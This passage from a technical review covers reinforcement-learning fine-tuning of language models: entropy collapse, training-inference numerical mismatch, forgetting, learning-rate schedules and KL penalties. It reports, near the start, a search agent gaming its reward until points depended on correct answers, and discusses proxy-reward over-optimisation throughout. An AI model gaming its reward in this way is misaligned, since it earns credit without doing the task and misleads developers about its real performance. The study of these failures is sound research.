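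Verma concludes that the structure of the reward caused the failure. The second collapse shows only that the original length limit wasn't the whole explanation. The stronger evidence is that the agent stopped gaming the reward once Verma made the behavioural points depend on a correct answer. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, because the project at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of 16 points either way. One later checkpoint first scored 66.7% on a trivia test, but 55.6% when Verma retested it on 500 questions per dataset.

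Software errors can produce the same curves. If evaluation formats prompts differently from training, reward can rise while the held-out score falls. This mismatch makes malformed answers common in evaluation but absent in training, and the problem appears from the first step. The loss can also mistakenly include text that a search tool returned, which trains the model to recite search results. It makes sense to rule out both errors before attributing the curves to the reward.

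### Entropy collapse

*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y).$$

A policy that answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which falls to 0.056 nats if it answers "yes" 99% of the time.

Verma describes a feedback loop that lowers entropy. Training makes successful responses more likely, so the policy tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes to reinforce. In GRPO, this loop can stop learning altogether. If a policy gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, about 85% of its 16-response groups contain only that answer. All the responses in such a group get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

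Verma also blames PPO-style clipping. With ε = 0.2, one update can usefully raise a token's probability from 80% to 96%, but only from 1% to 1.2%, so common tokens can gain far more probability per update than rare ones. According to Verma, entropy collapse typically appears between steps 20 and 50. Entropy per token falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, rewards within each group stop varying, and KL spikes.

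Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to write database queries. Without a KL penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10, collapsing within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. They also tried a penalty that started at β = 0.005, dropped to 0.001 at step 40 and ended at step 80. With this schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20, the model kept learning past step 100, and its final accuracy was about two points higher. Most of the reward came from whether a query returned the right result, so a KL penalty can help even when there is no learned reward model to exploit.

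A run can keep improving at low entropy. The 31-billion-parameter version of the model, trained on the same schedule, improved throughout training while its entropy fell from 0.17 to between 0.02 and 0.08. One version of Verma's search agent started at a similar level, 0.188, but stopped improving as its entropy fell to 0.070 over 250 steps. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, which would have interrupted the successful 31-billion-parameter run. Falling entropy is more worrying when accuracy has also stalled and most groups have identical rewards.

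### Numerical collapse

Numerical collapse starts when two programs running the same model compute different probabilities for the same tokens. Large training systems use an inference engine, such as vLLM, to generate responses quickly, one token at a time. A separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, then processes all the tokens in each finished response in parallel, recalculating their probabilities and computing the gradient.

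The two engines add numbers in different orders and round as they go, so their totals can differ. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Engines usually keep more digits while adding, which makes their errors much smaller, but the errors pass through dozens of layers. A token might end up with a probability of 50% in one engine and 49% in the other. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found positions where the two engines gave different tokens the highest probability.

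This makes training *off-policy*, which means that the samples come from a different policy from the one being updated. Let π be the probabilities from the training engine and μ those from the inference engine. The standard policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

but the system averages the same quantity over samples from μ. Responses that the inference engine overproduces therefore get too much weight. PPO's clip doesn't correct this. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the update ratio compares the new and old policies within the training engine, while the mismatch ratio compares the old policy across the two engines. The update ratio can be exactly 1 when the mismatch is large.

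The error grows with response length, because every token adds some error to the response's log-probability. Suppose each token's log-probability is off by 0.01. If the errors have random signs, the log-probability of a 1,000-token response is typically off by about 0.3. If they all have the same sign, it is off by 10, so the response's probability is off by a factor of about 22,000.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, a different team from the one that studied heavy-tailed rewards, proved a limit on the resulting gradient error:

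$$\|\nabla J_{\text{actual}}-\nabla J\|\le C\,T^2,$$

where $T$ is the response length and $C$ depends on the mismatch per token. The square comes from two effects. The engines' distributions over the text so far diverge further at each position, and the gradient adds up the errors from all $T$ positions. Tripling the length therefore raises the limit ninefold, although the actual error may grow more slowly.

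The team observed this failure when training Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems. Around step 100, the average response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Around step 300, the disagreement between the engines surged and validation accuracy collapsed. Longer responses automatically raise the team's measure of disagreement, which is summed over the whole response, but the jump in length came about 200 steps before the surge. The gradient also grew during training, although its useful part should shrink as the model learns the training problems. The team took this as a sign that noise was increasingly dominating the gradient.

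A lower learning rate suppressed the training-inference mismatch, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights as well as on rounding. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats the numerical discrepancy between the engines as roughly fixed, and attributes changes in the mismatch to samples generated with outdated weights. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a fixed error per token does more damage as responses get longer.

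Compressing the inference engine's copy of the model can make the mismatch much larger. When Verma stored that copy's weights in 4 bits each, 18.6% of token ratios fell outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. The compressed copy was also about 5% slower in that test.

### What importance sampling corrects

The usual remedy is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each response's contribution to the gradient by

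$$\rho=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

If the inference engine produces a response 4% of the time and the training engine gives it a probability of 2%, the response gets a weight of one half. Weighting whole responses this way makes the average gradient correct, but the weights can vary enormously. Suppose the log-ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.02. A weighted batch of 1,000-token responses is about as informative as an unweighted batch 67% of its size. For 10,000-token responses, the figure is about 2%, because a few responses have nearly all the weight.

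Practical versions therefore limit the weights. *Truncation* caps them at a chosen value $C$, and *masking* discards responses whose weight is above $C$. With $C=2$, truncation reduces a weight of 5 to 2, while masking discards the response. Both methods reduce the noise but bring back some of the bias.

Another option is to weight each token by its own ratio, which varies much less. But as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out, this corrects only the choice of the next token, given the text so far. Suppose the inference engine starts 60% of its responses with "Let", while the training engine would start only 50% that way. Token-level weighting corrects the update for "Let" itself, but responses that start with "Let" still make up 60% of the batch, so the tokens after "Let" are over-represented in the update.

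In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the corrections prolonged training, but only token-level truncation prevented a collapse. Most of the other corrected runs eventually collapsed more completely than the uncorrected one. Token-level truncation is less exact in theory than weighting whole responses, so its success suggests that noisy weights did more harm than the remaining bias. The experiment covered only one model and one task.

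Importance sampling also needs accurate records of how the inference engine drew each token. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, for example those that together account for 90% of the probability. A token with an original probability of 45% then has a 50% chance of being drawn, and the weight will be wrong if the engine reports 45%. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting the distribution the engine sampled from and passing token IDs directly to the training engine, since converting text back into tokens can split it differently. Even with accurate records, importance sampling compensates for the rounding differences without removing them.

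### Forgetting earlier skills

The same weights support many skills, but the reward covers only the tasks in training. An update that improves maths can make the model worse at something else without lowering the reward, so developers notice the loss only if they test other tasks.

In one documented case, forgetting caused training to collapse. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) used a single language model both as an agent and, with different prompts, to predict outcomes and revise the agent's actions. Training did not cover some of these supporting roles, which relied on the model's existing ability to follow instructions. As training continued, the model got worse at following those instructions, and in every run the training score eventually fell to 0.

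In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that drift can predict forgetting. In their simplest experiment, they trained a small network to recognise images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies could be fully correct. Forward KL on the new digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, using a quadratic fit. Reverse KL accounted for 93%, and several measures of change in the weights for only 34% to 58%. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the figure for forward KL was 71%. This is convenient because developers can measure KL on the new task without collecting prompts for every skill the model might lose.

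They also tested whether lower drift would reduce forgetting. For the digit task, they calculated the fully correct labels that stayed closest to the original network's answers. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which caused less than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels.

Reinforcement learning tends to drift less than supervised training because it reweights answers the policy already gives. Suppose a network is shown an image of an even digit, and any even digit counts as a correct answer. It spreads 80% of its probability equally over the five even digits and 20% over the odd ones. Removing the odd answers raises each even digit from 16% to 20% and gives a reverse KL of 0.22 nats. Supervised training that always uses "0" as the label for even digits can reach the same accuracy, but with a reverse KL of 1.83 nats.

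*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker relationship. It compared GRPO with two kinds of supervised training on two small language models and three tasks. The correlation between forward KL and the average loss of accuracy on other tasks was 0.52, so forward KL accounted for 27% of the variation in that loss.

Much of the difference probably comes from combining tasks with very different KL scales. Supervised runs on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, had KL values of roughly 800 to 1,250 and lost 20 to 30 points on other tasks. Supervised runs on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, lost 12 to 35 points at KL values of only 3 to 48. Calculated separately for each task, the correlation is 0.90 for both Countdown and MMLU, and 0.75 for IFEval, which tests instruction following.

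Those higher correlations are also uncertain, because each comes from only six runs and depends heavily on the GRPO runs, which had both low KL and little forgetting. Among the four supervised Countdown runs, the correlation is slightly negative. Chen and colleagues also estimated KL from only 100 examples and used a straight-line correlation, while Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve. KL is therefore useful for comparing quite different training methods on the same task, but the evidence doesn't support one safe limit for all tasks. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* found that helpfulness began to fall consistently at about 0.3 nats per token across several models, but only for fine-tuning on school maths problems.

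Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. both found that models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training, and both attribute this to training on the policy's own current outputs. A KL penalty wasn't the reason, since Shenfeld et al. didn't use one, and when Chen et al. removed theirs, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed similar except for Llama models on IFEval.

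Reinforcement learning can still cause serious forgetting, as Luo and colleagues observed in vision-language models that learned a series of tasks. A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests one reason: simulated reinforcement learning began to forget when the new target was far from what the policy already did. KL may also miss changes inside the model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning kept more of a model's original internal circuits than supervised training did, and suggests this helps explain the difference in forgetting.

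### When is drift the cause?

The evidence that drift causes harm is strongest for forgetting, because forgetting fell when Shenfeld and colleagues changed the labels to reduce drift. But KL on the new task measures only indirectly how much behaviour has changed on the old tasks.

In over-optimisation, drift is necessary but not sufficient, because it does harm only where the proxy is wrong.

A rise in KL and a fall in entropy often reflect the same change. For example, if the reference model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, reverse KL equals ln 2 minus the policy's entropy, so KL rises by the same amount that entropy falls. But a policy can also drift without losing entropy, by replacing one varied set of answers with another, so a high KL doesn't by itself show that entropy has collapsed.

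In numerical collapse, a sudden rise in KL is probably a symptom, because biased and noisy updates move the policy without improving its reward. Zhang and colleagues suspect that earlier training also moves the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects, which would make drift a contributing cause. Their learning-rate experiment can't show whether drift contributes, because a lower rate reduces drift, noise and update size together.

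Numerical collapse can happen without over-optimisation. In the Qwen run, the reward checked for correct answers, and training reward and validation accuracy both fell. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* shows that forgetting can also end a run this way. An over-optimising policy still gains proxy reward, so a fall in proxy reward points to another problem, though over-optimisation may have come first. Verma's search agent, for instance, was already losing accuracy at step 1,000, about 300 steps before it collapsed.

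## Do learning-rate schedules contain drift?

The *learning rate* is the number that multiplies each update to the model's weights. Lowering it during a run slows drift and, in some experiments, has also prevented a collapse. But a lower rate slows useful and harmful changes alike, so it can't correct a wrong reward.

### How much drift a schedule removes

Luo and colleagues' formula for the movement of a parameter extends easily to a changing rate. Suppose the parameter's gradient has mean μ and variance $V$, and the noise at different steps is uncorrelated. After updates with rates $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_N$, the expected squared movement is

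$$\Big(\sum_t\eta_t\Big)^2\mu^2+\Big(\sum_t\eta_t^2\Big)V.$$

The KL drift from the steady part of the gradient depends on the square of the summed learning rates, while the drift from noise depends on the sum of the squared rates.

A *linear schedule* lowers the rate by the same amount at every step. A *cosine schedule* follows half a cosine wave, so the rate falls slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. If $s$ is the fraction of the run completed and both schedules end at zero, the rates are $\eta_0(1-s)$ and $\eta_0(1+\cos\pi s)/2$. For a long run, each sum is $N$ times an average over $s$:

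$$\int_0^1\frac{1+\cos\pi s}{2}\,ds=\frac12,\qquad \int_0^1\Big(\frac{1+\cos\pi s}{2}\Big)^2ds=\frac{1+0+\frac12}{4}=\frac38,$$

$$\int_0^1(1-s)\,ds=\frac12,\qquad \int_0^1(1-s)^2\,ds=\frac13.$$

| Schedule | Sum of rates | Sum of squared rates | Aligned drift left | Noise drift left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $N\eta_0$ | $N\eta_0^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine to zero | $N\eta_0/2$ | $3N\eta_0^2/8$ | 1/4 | 3/8 |
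| Linear to zero | $N\eta_0/2$ | $N\eta_0^2/3$ | 1/4 | 1/3 |

At a constant learning rate, a 300-step run with aligned updates of 0.0001 nats each drifts by about 9 nats. Either schedule would cut that to 2.25 nats. If the updates were pure noise, either schedule would cut the drift from 0.03 nats to about 0.01.

These fractions assume that the average gradient and the Fisher matrix stay constant throughout, and that the optimiser only multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. The weights in Wang, Liu and colleagues' runs followed nearly straight paths, so a steady direction is a reasonable first approximation. The fractions also don't apply to a run that a KL penalty has already stopped from drifting further, because that run has reached the penalised optimum, whose distance from the reference depends on β and not on the learning rate.

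Part of the saving comes from training less. A cosine run needs twice as many steps to match the summed rates of a constant run, and its noise drift is then 3/4 of the constant run's. A constant run at half the rate would also need twice as many steps, but would have only 1/2 the noise drift. In general, if the noise is equally strong throughout, a constant rate gives the least noise drift for a given distance and number of steps.

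Lowering the rate helps when the noise gets worse. For a fixed sum of rates, the total noise drift is smallest when $\eta_tV_t$ is equal at every step, since otherwise moving a little of the rate from a step where this product is larger to one where it is smaller would reduce the total. The best rate is therefore proportional to $1/V_t$. If the variance doubles late in training, the rate should halve, and if the variance is highest at the start, the rate should begin low and rise.

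### Why slowing down does not correct the reward

When noise is small, the sum of the rates so far determines where the policy is. Different schedules then take it along the same path at different speeds. Gao's reinforcement learning formula, with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, shows how misleading a comparison at equal step counts can be. Suppose $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows in proportion to the summed rates, and a constant run reaches $d$ = 7.39 after 1,000 steps:

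| Run | $d$ | KL in nats | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, 1,000 steps | 7.39 | 55 | 0.00 |
| Cosine schedule, 1,000 steps | 3.69 | 14 | 1.28 |
| Constant rate, 500 steps | 3.69 | 14 | 1.28 |
| Cosine schedule, 2,000 steps | 7.39 | 55 | 0.00 |

Stopping the constant-rate run halfway would have given the same score as the cosine schedule did at 1,000 steps. The cosine schedule seems to have saved the run at that length, but doubling the length removes the whole gain.

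Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Precision*, give a formula that separates noise from a persistent error. Let $J$ be the objective the developers care about, and let the estimated gradient equal $\nabla J$ plus a bias $b$ and noise with variance $V$. If $L$ limits how quickly the slope of $J$ can change, one small step changes $J$ on average by at least roughly

$$\eta\,\|\nabla J\|^2+\eta\,\langle\nabla J,b\rangle-\tfrac12L\eta^2\big(V+\|b\|^2\big).$$

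Halving the learning rate halves the useful progress and the direct effect of the bias, but it quarters the last term, which comes mostly from noise. Lowering the rate therefore makes sense when gradients are noisy. A flawed reward, however, mainly adds bias, because it favours the same wrong outputs in batch after batch. If that bias points against $\nabla J$ and outweighs it, the policy gets worse however small the learning rate is.

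### Cutting the rate before a collapse

Zhang and colleagues developed their schedule to prevent the numerical collapse that training-inference mismatch can cause. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 maths problems, using 16 answers to each of 64 problems per update. They used no KL penalty. Clipping had no effect either, because they made only one update per batch, which kept the probability ratio that PPO clips at 1. The learning rate was therefore the main control on how far each update moved the policy.

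The 4-billion-parameter model collapsed near step 300 at a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but at $10^{-7}$ the mismatch stayed low. Zhang and colleagues argue that the slower run wasn't just a slowed-down version of the faster one, because the faster run improved steadily before collapsing, while the slower run surged at around step 1,500. But 1,500 steps at $10^{-7}$ have the same summed learning rate as 150 steps at $10^{-6}$, about half the total at which the faster run collapsed. The slower run's survival to that point is therefore weak evidence that the policy could safely go further.

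A rate of $10^{-7}$ also makes early training needlessly slow, since larger steps do no harm then. A fixed schedule could start with a higher rate, but it has to specify when the rate should fall, and Zhang and colleagues found that the number of passes through the data was a poor guide. With the full dataset, collapse came after about one and a half passes. With a quarter of the data, it took slightly more steps and at least six passes. With 2.5% of the data, the model was still improving after 300 steps, or about 60 passes. This is good evidence against timing the decay by passes, but not against timing it by steps, since training collapsed after similar numbers of steps on the full and quarter datasets.

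Their own rule uses response length as a warning. The jump in length that preceded the smaller model's collapse also occurred in the larger one. The rule works like this:

1. Find the step at which response length surges, and multiply it by about 1.8 to get the halving period.
2. Train at the full rate for one period.
3. Halve the rate, and halve it again after each further period, until it reaches 10% of its starting value.

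For the smaller model, with a period of 204 steps, the rate is $10^{-6}$ up to step 204, half that up to step 408, a quarter up to step 612 and an eighth up to step 816. It then stays at the 10% floor.

The team tried three halving periods on each model:

| Model | Length surge | Halving period | Period ÷ surge step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Step 110 | 125 | 1.1 | Stable |
| | | 204 | 1.9 | Stable, slightly better |
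| | | 250 | 2.3 | Collapse delayed but not prevented |
| 8B | Step 90 | 100 | 1.1 | No significant loss of performance |
| | | 160 | 1.8 | Best |
| | | 204 | 2.3 | Accuracy on AIME24 declined |

Starting the decay somewhat early did little harm, but starting it late led to failure. The rule improved both models' best validation accuracy and kept the gradient and the mismatch stable. The policies also kept more entropy.

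The schedule helped even when other remedies for the mismatch were not enough. Adding it to token-level masking prevented the collapse that masking alone had not, and adding it to token-level truncation raised accuracy and reduced spikes in the mismatch. The team also tried FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds more finely than bfloat16 for many values. Training collapsed in much the same way, but the schedule stabilised it with the same halving period as before.

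The evidence for using response length as the trigger is weaker. The two surges came only 20 steps apart, so one fixed timetable would probably have worked for both models. The best period for the larger model, 160 steps, lies between two periods that were stable for the smaller one. A better test would include models whose responses lengthen at very different times or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues measured reward, validation accuracy, collapse and numerical mismatch, but not true reward against KL from a reference, so their results can't show whether the schedule reduces over-optimisation. The schedule doesn't put a limit on drift. By about step 396, the summed learning rates for a period of 204 reach the total at which the constant-rate run collapsed, and they keep growing for as long as training continues. A run that is still healthy after that point has probably drifted further than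 the collapsed run had. The schedule probably helps by making the policy take smaller steps once it is far from where it started.

### Constant rates against cosine decay

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, report another collapse at a constant learning rate. They compared *adapters*, small sets of added weights that are trained while the model's original weights stay frozen, using GRPO with no KL penalty and a batch size of 64. In the run they plot, Qwen3 8B got better at solving MATH problems until about step 200, then its reward fell almost to zero by step 280. This didn't happen with a cosine schedule that raised the rate gradually over the first 10% of training (*warm-up*) and then lowered it to 15% of its peak. Kazakov and Javat state that constant rates caused collapse with every method they tried, but they plot only one run with one type of adapter.

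They blame the missing decay, since without it the optimiser keeps taking large steps late in training. This is doubtful because decay would have lowered the rate only slightly by the steps in question. Their runs on DeepMath-Hard, another set of maths problems, lasted 674 steps. On a cosine schedule of that length, the rate would still be about 90% of its peak at step 200 and 77% at step 280. MATH's usual training set is larger, so one pass through it would take longer and the rate would have fallen even less at those steps. The comparison appears to have changed warm-up and decay together, and the smaller early steps may have mattered more than the decay.

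Distance alone probably doesn't explain this collapse. Over 674 steps, the cosine schedule's learning rates add up to about 382 steps at the peak rate, whereas the constant run collapsed after 280 steps. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but a successful cosine run probably travels further than the constant run did before it failed.

Cosine decay didn't prevent every collapse. In LoRA, the most common type of adapter, a setting called *rank* limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in. With cosine decay, accuracy on DeepMath-Hard was 73.1% at rank 64 but 4.7% at rank 128. Increasing the batch size from 64 to 256, which makes each gradient estimate less noisy, reduced accuracy to 6.0% at rank 64 and 3.3% at rank 128.

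According to Kazakov and Javat, Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that constant learning rates were stable with large batches. A large batch reduces noise from the start, so a later decay has less to remove. A constant rate also lets developers start training without deciding when it will end.

*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) used constant learning rates, with no warm-up or decay, in all its reinforcement learning runs. The researchers trained models on maths problems for 272 steps using GRPO and a small KL penalty of β = 0.001. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 51.2% to 77.8%. Qwen3-4B finished at 85.2%, and its three runs varied little.

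Zhao and colleagues' Qwen3-4B runs stayed stable, even though their learning rates add up to about 28% more than those in Zhang and colleagues' run at the point where it collapsed. Zhao and colleagues limited responses to 3,072 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192, and mismatch errors accumulate with length. Zhao and colleagues also started from a post-trained model and used a weak KL penalty. Any of these differences could explain the stability. The Qwen3-4B runs also ended before step 300, so they are weak evidence for using a constant rate over a much longer period.

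### The same rate can produce different drift

A learning rate doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of KL, because optimisers turn gradients into updates in different ways. AdamW scales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update about equally strong in many directions. Zhao and colleagues tried a range of rates with both and chose the best by accuracy on held-out maths problems:

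| Starting model | Best rate, AdamW | Best rate, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2B model pretrained with AdamW | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ | $4.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 1.2B model pretrained with Muon | $4.0\times10^{-6}$ | $16.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $5.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| Qwen3-4B | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $4.0\times10^{-6}$ |

They then measured forward KL from the starting policy, using 1,000 held-out maths prompts with four responses to each. At the same learning rate, AdamW generally caused more drift than Muon. Muon needed a higher rate to reach a similar KL, and at the best rates it caused more drift than AdamW on both Qwen3 models. Final accuracy was about the same with either optimiser.

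Differences in update size explain only part of this. At a given rate, AdamW's typical update was 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as Muon's, while Muon's best rates were two to four times as high as AdamW's. The direction of the updates also matters. On Qwen3-1.7B at the best rates, Muon's total change to an average weight matrix was 3.7 times as large as AdamW's, but its largest change in any single direction was smaller. KL depends on how strongly the changed directions affect the outputs, which the Fisher matrix measures, so distance in the weights is a poor substitute for KL.

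KL was also the better predictor of forgetting, though an imprecise one. On each of the four starting models, the optimiser with the lower KL at its best learning rate did better on average across six unrelated tests, but most of these differences were within the variation between runs. For the Qwen3 models, losses on general text and chat data were not consistently linked to KL.

Anyone comparing schedules should record KL as well as the learning rate. Otherwise, a change of optimiser can look like an effect of the schedule.

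### When the rate should rise

Sometimes the most damaging steps come at the beginning. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, studied this in supervised fine-tuning, where the *loss* measures how improbable the model finds the example answers. They proved that, under certain smoothness assumptions, one step can increase the loss on old tasks by at most

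$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal L}+C_2\,\eta^2\mathcal L,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss on the current batch. The proof has two parts. A small step can change the log-probability of an old answer only in proportion to the rate times the size of the gradient. The gradient, in turn, depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target's, and a standard inequality (Pinsker's) limits that gap to a multiple of the square root of the loss.

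The FINCH schedule sets the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\mathcal L}$, where $\mathcal L$ is the loss, so that the main term of the bound stays constant. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the rate doubles. FINCH uses a running average of the loss to keep the rate steady, and it caps the rate. By contrast, a cosine schedule takes its largest steps soon after warm-up.

One experiment taught models facts about invented authors and then tested them on four general benchmarks:

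| Model | Schedule | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| | Standard, lower rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| | FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 83.3% | −9.0 points |
| | Standard, lower rate | 69.5% | −1.4 points |
| | FINCH | 84.3% | −1.2 points |

Lowering the learning rate throughout training reduced forgetting but also prevented much of the learning. FINCH avoided most of this trade-off, so the order of large and small steps must have affected where the models ended up. A schedule can therefore change the path a model takes as well as its speed, at least in supervised fine-tuning.

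This rule doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO compute a loss to obtain a gradient, and the value of that loss doesn't measure the distance to a target. FINCH also doesn't put a fixed limit on total forgetting, because the bound in Prashant and colleagues' analysis grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### The missing comparison

To test whether a schedule can reduce over-optimisation other than by stopping the policy sooner, researchers could repeat Gao's design with one policy and one flawed reward model. They would train under several schedules, vary the length of each run so that the KL ranges overlap, and compare gold scores at the same KL. If the curves coincided, the schedules would be working like early stopping, as the KL penalty did in Gao's experiments. If one schedule gave a higher gold score at the same KL, it would have steered the policy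 towards better outputs.

The teams led by Zhang, Kazakov and Zhao didn't make this comparison. They mainly rewarded correct answers to maths problems and tested for collapse, accuracy or forgetting. FINCH's results make it plausible that a schedule could change more than speed, but Prashant and colleagues measured the loss of old skills, and their training had no proxy reward to exploit.

### Lowering β along with the learning rate

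Some runs change the KL penalty on the same timetable as the learning rate. Jung (2026), in *Dropout-GRPO*, did this while training a model that reasons partly in its hidden states instead of in words. The rate $\eta_t$ followed a cosine schedule after warm-up, and the penalty weight followed the rate:

$$\beta_t=\beta_0\,\frac{\eta_t}{\eta_{\max}}.$$

Jung reasons that the learning rate multiplies both the push from the reward and the pull from the penalty. With a fixed β, lowering the rate weakens both equally, so they still balance at the same policy. Jung wanted to let the policy drift further from the reference, past this balance point. If β falls with the rate, the pull on each step shrinks with the square of the rate, and the balance point moves away from the reference.

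In the three-answer example, cutting β from 1 to 0.25 moved the optimum from 0.12 to 3.67 nats and lowered the true reward from 0.14 to −0.70. A real run wouldn't move that far, because its learning rate would be falling at the same time. On a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls to a quarter of its peak two thirds of the way through the run, when only about 6% of the summed rates remain. If β follows the same schedule, the total pull toward the reference model falls by a quarter over the whole run, since the sum of $\eta_t\beta_t$ drops from 1/2 to 3/8 of its value at constant peak settings.

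The evidence for lowering β during training is very limited. Jung's complete system raised GSM8K accuracy from 27.29% to 29.01%, but it included several other changes, and Jung didn't test the falling β separately. The system also renewed the reference model every 500 steps of a 3,000-step run, which separately loosened the restraint. Kakkar and colleagues' database model also did well with a β that fell to zero, but they compared it with no penalty rather than a fixed one.

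Lowering the learning rate and the KL coefficient β together makes some sense when the reward is reliable and the KL penalty is holding back useful learning. With a learned reward model, however, lowering β weakens the penalty late in training, when over-optimisation is most likely. A developer who wants a lower learning rate without extra drift would do better to keep β fixed.

### Setting the rate from step divergence

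Robot control often uses a schedule that responds to KL directly. Yan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *P^3*, trained a humanoid robot in simulation to cross stepping stones, stairs and gaps. They used PPO with a target of 0.02 nats for the step divergence, and adjusted the learning rate as follows:

- If the step divergence exceeds 0.04, divide the rate by 1.5, but never go below $10^{-5}$.
- If it is below 0.01, multiply the rate by 1.5, but never go above $10^{-2}$.
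- Otherwise, leave the rate unchanged.

The factor of 1.5 suits these thresholds. For small steps, KL grows with the square of the learning rate, so one adjustment changes the KL per step by a factor of about 2.25. A KL just above 0.04 would fall to about 0.018, and one just below 0.01 would rise to about 0.023, both near the target.

The rule is still useful alongside PPO's clipping. Lian (2025) explains in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that clipping can't strictly limit the size of a step. The clipped term doesn't pull a probability ratio back once it has passed the limit, and updates from other samples can push it further. Measuring the step divergence catches large steps that clipping allows.

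Yan and colleagues say that, without the adaptive rate, some algorithms collapse abruptly late in training, but they give no data for this. Their simplest baseline used the same settings, including the adaptive rate, but was still unstable and hadn't converged after 15,000 rounds of training.

Part of that baseline's trouble was a poor estimate of KL. Its policy turned sensor readings into a random internal code and chose an action from the code. Estimating KL from a single draw of the code gave about three times the correct value. At that error, the rule would cut the learning rate when the true step divergence was only 0.013 nats, well inside the intended range. An estimator biased upwards can therefore make a KL-based schedule slow training unnecessarily, and one biased downwards would allow oversized steps.

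Even with a perfect estimate, the rule limits only the speed of drift. Suppose every update has a step divergence of exactly 0.02 nats. After 100 updates in unrelated directions, the total drift is about 2 nats. If the updates all point in the same direction, the small-step formula gives 100² × 0.02 = 200 nats. That figure is far outside the range where the formula is accurate, but the step divergence would be 0.02 nats in both cases, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

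The rule also speeds up training when a policy's steps become small, raising the learning rate by 50% at each adjustment until the steps are large again or the rate reaches its ceiling. This is useful for Yan and colleagues' robots, which learned to walk from scratch and had no pretrained behaviour to preserve. For a pretrained policy, it could restart drift just as training was levelling off. A developer who wants to cap total drift has to measure KL against a frozen reference and stop training, or strengthen the penalty, when the KL reaches the limit.

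## Do other regularisers work better than a fixed KL penalty?

Several alternatives have beaten a fixed KL penalty in tests on small models. Most of those tests rewarded correct answers and measured accuracy, so they provide little evidence about over-optimisation. The evidence is strongest for resetting the reference policy and for penalising steep gradients, because tests of these two methods also compared the proxy reward with a separate measure of true reward.

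### Moving the reference

A *reference reset* replaces the frozen reference with the current policy every so many updates. The penalty then restrains only the drift since the last reset. If every round of training reaches its optimum, the result is easy to calculate, because each round tilts the policy from the round before:

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

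After $i$ rounds at penalty weight β, the policy is the same as after a single round at β/$i$. In the three-answer example, four rounds at β = 1 end at the β = 0.25 optimum, where the policy was much worse than before training. In theory, then, resets have the same effect as lowering β, but take more rounds.

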